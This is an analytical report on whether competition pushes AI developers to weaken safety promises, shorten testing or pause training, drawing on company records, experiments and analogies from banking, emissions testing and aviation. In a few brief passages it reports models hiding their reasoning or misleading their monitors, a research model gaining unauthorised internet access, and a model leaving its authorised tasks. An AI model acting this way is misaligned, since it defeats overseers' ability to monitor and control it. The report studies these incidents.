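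Talk can also change the payoffs, which could matter even in a prisoner's dilemma. Years of hostile language may make each side mind the other's success more. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.4 if enmity is 0.5, but only 0.25 if enmity rises to 0.8. Claims that the winner will dominate the world could have a similar effect, even if they are false, by making the prize look larger.

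### Evidence that talk changed behaviour

Race talk is common, but that alone does not show it has any effect. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 and compared four ways of describing AI. Competition was the most common, ahead of killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. An earlier study in the series, CSET's *Mainframes*, treats such language as an indicator of opinion, which it could be without influencing opinion.

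Stronger evidence would show a government or company changing course after an increase in race talk, without having learned anything new about its rival. Records of the decision would help, especially if officials cited the talk as a reason. It would also help to compare similar governments or companies that had heard different accounts of the same rival.

Evidence from the United States partly supports this case. Officials in the Biden administration told Axios that they had calculated every move to stop China from getting ahead in AI. This shows that a belief about China shaped policy, including the chip controls of 2022, but the officials had sources for that belief besides company lobbyists. Pentagon requests for AI money more than doubled while contractors were warning about China, but AI also improved greatly in those years, which could help explain the increase.

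*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the arms race framing has led the United States to sacrifice regulation. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China. Less than two months later, the Senate rejected the proposed ban on state AI laws, so agreement about the race did not produce agreement to deregulate. When California's governor vetoed SB 1047, he objected mainly that it covered only the largest models and did not account for how risky their uses were. Opponents' warnings about China may have influenced him, but his stated reasons do not show it.

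There is less evidence from China. Sacks was in Shanghai for a conference in July 2025 when the White House published its plan for winning the race. A Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared this effect, but one person's remark does not show that the Chinese government changed any decision.

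The clearest evidence that words can change behaviour comes from laboratory experiments. In a 2004 study, Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had people play a prisoner's dilemma, telling some that it was the "Community Game" and others that it was the "Wall Street Game". About two-thirds of the first group cooperated, compared with about a third of the second, although the payoffs were identical. The name had this effect even though, in theory, beliefs about the other player should not matter in this game. But the players were playing for small sums, whereas a developer deciding how long to test a model has contracts, investors and much better information about its rivals.

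## What developers have done under competitive pressure

The companies' conduct is better evidence than a laboratory game, though some of the record is much more reliable than the rest. Anyone can compare a company's written policy with the previous version. Press reports about safety tests usually rely on a few unnamed people. Employees who warn about their employers know more than outsiders, but they often describe what they fear will happen rather than what has happened.

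### Policies that depend on rivals

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model needs safeguards before release if its abilities reach the "High" level, meaning they could make existing routes to severe harm easier. A model at the "Critical" level, which could open up new routes, also needs safeguards during development. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025), OpenAI wrote that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements".

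OpenAI attached four conditions to such an adjustment: it would confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. Weakening safeguards secretly would therefore break the policy. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions, and its leaders can overrule the internal group that reviews safeguards.

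The condition about overall risk is easier to meet for misuse than for accidents, so a rival's carelessness is a much better excuse for relaxing protection against misuse. Suppose a rival's model gives terrorists a 5 per cent chance of carrying out a large attack. If OpenAI's model would help the same terrorists in the same way, releasing it adds almost nothing to the danger. But if each model has an independent 5 per cent chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one escapes rises to 9.75 per cent with two models and about 23 per cent with five.

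Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its V3.2 model in December 2025 without mentioning any safety tests for dangerous abilities. DeepSeek may have run tests and not published the results. This was the kind of release that OpenAI had in mind, though with a weaker model. The article says the model was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but warns that such releases strengthen the argument for American companies to cut corners too.

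Anthropic had made a stronger promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, except in an extreme emergency. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that commitment in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes the new position as "competitor-contingent", meaning that Anthropic will consider a pause depending on what other developers do. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to Foxxe Labs' *AI Safety Alliance Fractures as Companies Abandon Safety Commitments Under Competitive Pressure*, Anthropic's reason was that the world could become less safe if Anthropic stopped while less careful developers carried on.

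The institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned promises to pause. One of its reviewers complained that developers in general now excuse themselves from applying their policies strictly when competitors do not. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that these voluntary promises began to erode before governments had replaced them with anything durable.

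These changes are the best evidence that competition makes companies more reckless, because OpenAI and Anthropic cited their rivals' behaviour as the reason for them. However, they show only what the companies permit themselves to do, and a company may never use that permission. In an assurance game, a promise to be as careful as one's rivals can even support mutual care, if everyone can see what the others are doing. But with nine or ten serious developers, one careless company is enough to release all the others from their promises.

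The older promises may also never have offered much protection. When Anthropic made its promise in 2023, its models were far from the abilities that would have triggered a pause, so keeping it required no sacrifice. The company withdrew the promise as its models came closer to those abilities. An unconditional promise that lasts only until it becomes hard to keep offers the public little more than a conditional one, although withdrawing it does give the public a warning.

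In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework again, this time to add stricter monitoring and earlier safeguards, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company said much of the old framework dated from 2023 and its models were now reaching the thresholds described in that document.

### Shorter tests and late documents

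OpenAI unveiled GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests for catastrophic dangers into about a week to meet the launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the launch had been stressful for staff but denied that the company had cut corners. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, later alleged in a lawsuit that Altman had brought the launch forward to beat Google. If true, this would link the shortened testing directly to competition with Google.

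The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days for evaluations that had once taken months. One person who had tested GPT-4 over six months said that testers had discovered some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that Johannes Heidecke, then in charge of preparedness at OpenAI, responded that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. Automation does save time, since a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight, but it helps less with finding dangers that nobody has thought to test for, like those found two months into testing GPT-4.

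Companies also published safety documents late or not at all. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety document about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without one, saying that the model was not at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its safety document in August. None of the three companies blamed competition, and a late document does not prove that a company skipped the tests, since it may have tested the model properly and been slow to write up the results.

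Competitive pressure does not always reduce testing. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" after Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's GPT-5 on important measures. *AI Roundup 147*, a newsletter, reports that he moved staff to improving ChatGPT and put off work on advertising, shopping agents and a personal assistant, so the known delays were to other products. It also reports that Google delayed Deep Think, a version of Gemini 3, for safety evaluations before releasing it.

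Since then, developers have had less excuse for not publishing safety documents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety report with each new frontier model. The Future of Life Institute found that five of the nine companies it rated had published and updated fuller safety frameworks by June 2026, but almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished some of their tests only "after some period of broad internal use". The delay matters because a capable model can do damage before it goes on sale, as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed.

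OpenAI now says it reviews safety before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), it also trains frontier models without live internet access and requires safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* adds that OpenAI has built a "control room" that can stop research models' output within 35 seconds of an order. These accounts come from OpenAI itself, but the measures apply to the stage of development that the shortened tests of 2024 and 2025 had left most exposed.

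### What employees say

Employees have linked haste to commercial pressure for years. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, wrote when he left in May 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, before his shares in the company vested, NDTV reported. Giving up that money gave his resignation more weight than an ordinary complaint. It is good evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence that he was right, since an equally sincere colleague might have stayed.

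By November, the complaints were coming from many more people than the few who had left. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* summarises an Axios investigation that drew on more than two dozen sources. The sources said that some unreleased models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some staff wanted new training to stop. Others feared that their leaders would put profit before safety, and Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are* reports that they thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

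OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. The staff were mostly describing what they expected their leaders to do, and within a week Anthropic had announced a delay. The two dozen staff may also not be typical, because their companies employ thousands and reporters are more likely to hear from worried employees. Their account of how the models behaved is more useful than their predictions about their employers, because they saw the behaviour themselves.

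Departures can be hard to interpret. Heidecke, who had defended the shorter tests, left OpenAI in July 2026. The company then placed his safety team under Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the merger would give safety engineers an earlier say in how the company built and launched its models, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*. A critic could reply that safety staff will find it harder to obstruct research if they report to the head of research. A few weeks later, Glaese enforced the first of OpenAI's training pauses, which supported Chen's view.

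### Models withheld and training stopped

Anthropic made the largest known sacrifice in the first half of 2026, when it delayed the public release of its Claude Mythos model. Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and could write programs to exploit them for less than $50 each. Anthropic therefore gave the model to only a handful of trusted organisations in early April, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. In June it released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

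Some of the restriction was involuntary. In June, the American government barred foreigners from Anthropic's most powerful models for more than two weeks, but Anthropic had decided to wait months earlier. OpenAI did not wait as long, and by July it had released GPT-5.6 with official approval.

OpenAI's pauses began that summer, after the attack on Hugging Face and after OpenAI judged that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. In August it said it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Glaese as saying that people were "unable to proceed with their workloads" until the training met the new requirements.

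A second stoppage followed on 20 September, when a research model in training used a faulty network setting to get limited internet access. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the incident.

OpenAI then held back an entire model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters. On 18 November OpenAI said it held back such models when it needed "more time to meet our safety standards". Google had meanwhile released four Gemini 4 models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The last came out the same day as OpenAI's statement, and Google said it ranked first on an index of coding ability.

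On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a new model, by at least six weeks. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety projects. The company has also built restricted computing clusters and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* adds that it postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited the internal use of another. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January.

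Tech Trenches, a sceptical blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when training starts. The company also kept selling new products, releasing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. But the blog accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal penalties. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

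A six-week delay also sets a company back less when its development is speeding up. If Anthropic's development has doubled in speed within a year, as the nonprofit evaluator METR estimates, losing six full weeks in a year would still leave it with the equivalent of 92 weeks of progress at the old speed, instead of 104. The actual loss should be smaller because Anthropic is continuing smaller research projects.

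WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Anthropic was also joining a set of stock indexes that day, and funds that track them had to buy the shares, so the rise does not show that investors value caution.

The table brings together the main cases.

| Date | What the company gave up or kept | Was competition the stated reason? | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
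| May 2024 | OpenAI kept its launch date for GPT-4o and reportedly tested for about a week | No. OpenAI denied cutting corners | Google held its developer conference a day later |
| April 2025 | OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards | Yes | DeepSeek released V3.2 in December without publishing safety tests |
| April 2025 | OpenAI reportedly cut some tests from months to days | No. OpenAI credited automation | Google published a safety document three weeks late |
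| February 2026 | Anthropic gave up its promise to pause | Yes | Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened their promises |
| February to June 2026 | Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos and part of its lead | No. It cited the danger of cyberattacks | OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 by July |
| August 2026 | OpenAI gave up two weeks of training and postponed its largest run | No. It cited safety standards | Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into real systems during tests |
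| September 2026 | OpenAI gave up 11 days of training and evaluation | No. It was responding to an incident | Anthropic released Opus 5.5 |
| October 2026 onwards | OpenAI gave up the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No. It cited safety standards | Google released four Gemini 4 models, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| November 2026 | Anthropic gave up at least six weeks of pretraining | No. It cited security and alignment | Google released the last of its four Gemini 4 models |

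Both companies cited competition when they loosened a written promise, but not when reporters accused them of rushing. This may be because rushing is more embarrassing to admit. A company can present a conditional promise as realism, but "we tested less because Google was about to launch" sounds like negligence. The middle column therefore doesn't reliably show how often competition was the real cause.

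### How independent reviewers rate the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, publishes the best-known comparison of company practices. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Grade | Score | Grade in December 2025 |
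|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D− | 0.88 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not rated |

Four companies' grades fell and only Meta's rose. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said that "the capabilities race has become more extreme" and that companies had backed away from the idea that they should release systems only with suitable safety measures. Companies scored highest for sharing information and lowest for existential safety, the category that covers plans for keeping control of very powerful AI. No company scored above D+ in that category. Companies did worst on precautions that customers cannot see in the product, which is where the economic models predict the most neglect.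 But nobody yet knows how to control very powerful AI reliably, so a company without rivals might have scored badly too.

The companies closest to the frontier received the best grades, while those further behind mostly did badly. This fits the idea that a lead lets a developer be careful and that followers take more risks. But leading companies also have more money for safety teams and attract more attention from journalists and governments, and either could explain the ranking.

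The grades partly measure openness. The four companies with the lowest grades are the four that did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral told AFP that the method did not suit its open-weight approach. Companies also gain marks on one indicator for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with it. The evidence stops in early June, so the ratings do not cover the attack on Hugging Face or any of the pauses that followed.

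### What competition explains

Nobody can observe how these companies would behave without rivals, so the closest substitute is to compare one company when it had less competition and when it had more. OpenAI had a long lead when it was preparing GPT-4, and it spent about six months testing and improving the model before releasing it in March 2023. By May 2024, Google and Anthropic had models of similar quality, and OpenAI reportedly spent about a week on the main safety tests of GPT-4o. This is what one would expect if competition made companies reckless. But GPT-4o was a much smaller step beyond earlier models than GPT-4 had been, and its testers had more experience and better tools. Even without rivals, OpenAI would probably have tested GPT-4o for less than six months, though perhaps for longer than a week.

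Carelessness also has causes unrelated to competition. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had improved at hacking faster than its safety assumptions allowed for, and the September escape began with a faulty setting. Engineers with no competitors make such mistakes too, but competition could have contributed by leaving less time to question the assumptions or check the settings. To show that it did, an investigator would need records of checks that staff proposed and managers rejected to save time.

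OpenAI paused training twice, both times after its systems had got out of a test environment. Stopping after an accident is better than carrying on, but it is little evidence of how careful a company is beforehand. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos is stronger evidence of care, because the company acted on its own test results, before anyone had misused the model on a large scale.

Yet withholding Mythos also fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leading developer uses its lead to take more care over safety. Amodei says Anthropic was several months ahead when it withheld the model. He has also said that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead". Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes this passage, thinks the company makes such sacrifices only some of the time. A company that is careful only when it is ahead is still responding to competition.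 Restraint by a company that is level or behind would be stronger evidence against the claim. The closest example is OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra while Google was claiming first place in coding, although releasing a model that exceeds its instructions might also have driven customers away.

Some of the restraint serves the company as well as the public. Anthropic delayed its next model partly to protect the weights from theft, which could give a rival the results of billions of dollars of work. Competition gives Anthropic a reason to pay for this security, but much less reason to pay for alignment work that customers would never notice. A breakdown of how the 100 transferred employees spend their time would therefore be more informative than the length of the delay.

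Critics also contrast Anthropic's caution with its lobbying. Common Dreams (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who says the company should be judged by its actions and that its lobbying suggests it wants little oversight. His argument concerns what Anthropic would do if a law restrained every developer. The delay happened without such a law, and a company could sincerely slow down for six weeks on its own while opposing a regulator's power to stop it for six months.

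OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026 while competitors released new models, so having close rivals doesn't always prevent a developer from stopping. Competition may still shorten pauses, because a company that pauses for six weeks under pressure might have paused for six months without it. Outsiders could assess this better if developers published how many days passed between the end of training and release, which planned tests they dropped, and how far ahead they believed they were at the time.

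## What experiments and other industries show

Experiments and older industries allow better comparisons than the AI companies' own record. Researchers can set the rules of a game in an experiment, and in older industries they can compare firms with many competitors to firms with few. However, none of these settings closely resembles frontier AI.

### A race between paired players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired strangers online and asked each to play a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round onwards, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and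 players who tied split the prize. If both players chose safe development, each earned only 1 unit that round, so most of the money was in the prize.

Only the winner risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was the winner's share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a maximum of 60 per cent, for example, a winner who had been unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20 per cent chance of a setback.

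Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely under the 90 per cent cap than under the 60 per cent cap, but people played unsafely about 56 per cent of the time under both. They also expected a player's general taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it did not.

The higher cap may have made no difference because a small cut in safety greatly raises a player's expected total under either cap. In a nine-round race against a rival who is always safe, a player who is also always safe ties and ends with 59 units. A single unsafe move would win the race and bring the total to 110.4 units, unless there is a setback. Under the 90 per cent cap, that move carries a 10 per cent chance of a setback, so the player can expect about 99 units. Under the 60 per cent cap, the player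 can expect about 103.

The researchers added the 10 per cent cap later, and players under it were unsafe 64 per cent of the time. But they ran the three versions in different months with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the players under the 10 per cent cap and 23 per cent under the 60 per cent cap. Once the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk, the difference between the caps was no longer statistically significant.

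The other findings need confirmation because they come from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they did not predict. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern is that players tended to make an unsafe move after their rival made one. In one version of the analysis, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 2.3, which would raise a 45 per cent chance to 65 per cent. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others from the start. In a model that allows for such differences, the estimate is less than half as large as in the comparable main regression, and it narrowly misses statistical significance.

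The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests, and it gives only limited support to the prediction by Stafford and colleagues that the player who is behind will gamble. After a round in which both players had been safe, a player who was further ahead was less likely to make an unsafe move, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player's own unsafe move, being ahead was instead associated with slightly more unsafe play. One likely reason is that reckless players get ahead by making unsafe moves.

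Above all, the experiment never varied the level of competition, since every player had one rival and raced for the same prize. To find out whether competition makes people reckless, researchers would also need to test players who developed the technology alone, faced several rivals or competed for a smaller prize. The risk in the game also fell only on the player who took it. Real developers can put others at risk too, so they could be more reckless than these players, although some people are more careful with others' safety than with their own money.

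### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to language models. Fernández Domingos and Han are among the co-authors, so this is not an independent check of their experiment. Over the first five rounds, the models differed enormously:

| Player | Share of unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
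| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

A model with an average similar to people's did not necessarily make decisions the way people did. People's choices depended mostly on what their rival had just done, while GPT-5.4-nano's followed no clear pattern. Nearly all of Claude Opus 5's decisions were unsafe under the 10 per cent cap and almost none were under the 90 per cent cap, so it responded far more sharply to the risk than people did.

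When Pham and colleagues told a model that its company's executive liked risk, rather than that the executive avoided it, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The models may not always have understood the game. In a detailed test, one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time.

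These trials did vary the number of competitors, but the payoffs changed with it, so they don't isolate the effect of adding rivals. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players. The results are weak evidence of how company executives behave. They would be more relevant if companies let AI agents make decisions about speed and safety, because the choice of model and the wording of its instructions could then have large effects.

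### Athletes who are behind

Professional athletes have more at stake than players in an online game. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) covers 3,763 weightlifters who competed at the Olympics and at world and European championships from 1990 to 2006. Each lifter announces the weight before each of six attempts. A heavier weight earns a better score if the lift succeeds, but the lift is more likely to fail, so the announced weight shows how much risk the lifter is taking.

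Lifters took more risk the further they were behind the leader, but only down to sixth place. A lifter in sixth announced about 1.8 kilograms more than the same lifter would in first, half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Below sixth, the extra risk shrank, and after seventeenth place it disappeared. Genakos and Pagliero think this is because catching up becomes less likely further down the ranking. The pattern is close to Stafford and colleagues' prediction that capable laggards gamble but weak ones do not. By analogy, the most reckless AI developer would be one just behind the leaders.

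However, *Leading effect, risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* examined professional teams in a natural experiment and did not find that trailing teams took the extra risks theory predicts. The difference may come from the sport or from how the researchers measured risk. Even a clear result from sport would not account for danger to the public, since a weightlifter who fails a lift loses a medal but harms nobody in the audience.

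### Banks and the value of staying in business

The longest debate about competition and risk is in banking. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Michael Keeley (1990) tried to explain why American banks had become more fragile. More than 1,600 of them failed or needed official help between 1980 and 1994. For decades, laws had limited where banks could open branches and what interest they could pay. These limits on competition made a banking licence valuable, so a bank's owners had a lot to lose if it failed. Keeley argued that competition had eroded this value.

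A hypothetical bank can make safe loans that earn 10, or gamble on loans that earn 30 half the time and ruin it otherwise. Insurance repays the depositors if the bank fails, so the owners lose only its future profits. The gamble is worth 15 minus half of those future profits, so it beats safe lending when future profits are below 10. A bank that lends safely while protected from competition, with future profits of 50, will gamble once competition cuts those profits to 5.

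Keeley compared large American banking companies and used the ratio of a bank's market value to its book value as a sign of market power. Those with more market power held more capital against losses. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which indicates that the depositors, who stood to lose money, considered them safer. But good management might give a bank both a high market value and low risk, regardless of competition.

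John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló (2005) argued the opposite in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*. They argued that banks without competitors charge more for loans, and that expensive loans push borrowers into riskier projects. Suppose a shopkeeper borrows 100 and can choose between a project that always returns 120 and one that returns 130 half the time and nothing otherwise. If she has to repay 105, the safe project leaves her 15 and the risky one 12.5 on average. If she has to repay 115, the safe project leaves her 5 and the risky one 7.5. The higher interest rate leads her to choose the risky project, which makes the bank's loan riskier too.

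Later tests have not settled whether competition makes banks riskier. In a study of 69 countries from 1980 to 1997, Thorsten Beck, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Ross Levine (2006) found fewer banking crises where a few banks dominated, but also where the law restricted competition less, so a market with a few large banks can still be competitive. American states opened their borders to outside banks at different times, which allows a cleaner comparison. Using these differences in timing, Liangliang Jiang, Ross Levine and Chen Lin (2017) found that competition increased banks' risk. But Jith Jayaratne and Philip Strahan (1998) found that loan losses fell sharply after states let banks open branches more freely, partly because better banks took business from worse ones.

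Diana Zigraiova and Tomas Havranek (2016) combined 598 estimates from 31 studies and found that the average effect of bank competition on financial stability was close to zero. An average near zero can hide large effects in opposite directions, but the evidence from banking, the most heavily studied industry, does not support a general rule that competition makes firms reckless.

The prospect of future profits could make AI developers either more careful or more reckless. If Keeley's mechanism applies to them, a developer with valuable future business has more to lose from a disaster, so fierce competition that wiped out its expected profits would remove a reason to be careful. In the race models, a more valuable prize makes developers more reckless. Keeley's bank already owns its future profits and can keep them by being careful, while a developer in a race has to beat its rivals to get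 them.

### Emissions tests and the customer who wants leniency

The strongest evidence for a race to the bottom comes from garages in New York State. The state requires emissions tests and licenses private garages to perform them at fixed prices, about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages cannot compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. Owners whose car fails are 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and the garage also loses their repair business.

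In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. They counted each station's competitors within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. About 93 per cent of cars passed, and each extra competitor raised the pass rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points. That is about one extra pass for every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed.

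A difference in the rules for older and newer cars suggests that cheating caused this. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before the test, but the car's computer then reports that some of its self-checks are incomplete. New York accepted two incomplete checks on cars from 2000 or earlier and only one on newer cars, so cheating was easier on the older ones. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate of older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on newer ones. If garages in busy areas just had better mechanics, the pass rate of newer cars should have risen too.

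Competition also had no clear effect on test results for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. Bennett and colleagues also looked at 442 stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, so they have no customers to lose. These stations were no more lenient when they had more neighbours. The estimates imply that they passed fewer vehicles, so areas with more stations probably differ in other ways that the comparison does not account for.

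New stations responded to competitors about four times as strongly as established ones. But they started out stricter, and the estimates imply that they became more lenient than established stations only with at least five competitors nearby. A new AI company might feel similar pressure in a crowded market, though it could also compete on price, which these stations could not.

Each competitor's effect was small compared with the cheating that already existed. Earlier studies of an older type of test, cited by Bennett and colleagues, estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20 to 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed. Stricter limits may not help much while testers can manipulate the results. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that when a state tightened its emissions standards, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

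Carmakers have cheated on emissions tests too. Volkswagen installed devices that recognised when a car was being tested and changed how it ran. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked fiercer competition to more cheating, using emissions measurements and data on prices, standards and the number of similar cars a buyer could choose instead. This research is closer to AI development than the New York study because it concerns companies that design a product.

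An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a way to make pollution auditors more honest. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator and 473 industrial plants that had to hire private auditors. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the legal limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment does not show which change mattered most, but it suggests that letting plants choose and pay their own auditors caused much of the dishonesty.

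### Aircraft that everyone wants to be safe

Air passengers want the plane to be safe, so airlines, unlike emissions stations, have a commercial reason to be careful. Nancy Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Those with lower profits tended to have more accidents and other safety incidents afterwards, especially the smaller ones. An airline short of money may delay maintenance or hire less experienced staff.

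Competition could reduce safety in this way if it lowers profits. But after Congress ended federal control over airline fares and routes in 1978, competition became much fiercer and the accident rate of large American airlines kept falling. Airlines still had to meet the safety standards of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Better aircraft and navigation also helped, so the rate might have fallen even faster without the new competition.

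The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this protection can fail. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a more efficient version of its best-selling jet. American Airlines, which had been loyal to Boeing, ordered large numbers of Airbus aircraft in July 2011, and within weeks Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 instead of designing a new plane. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

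*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a 2020 report by the US House of Representatives' transport committee, blamed the aircraft's two fatal crashes on financial pressure to compete with Airbus, along with faulty assumptions, concealment and weak oversight. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the new model required pilots to train in a simulator, so the company had a reason to play down the new software. One Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, a delay the company considered potentially catastrophic.

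The FAA had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees, who were supposed to represent the regulator. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

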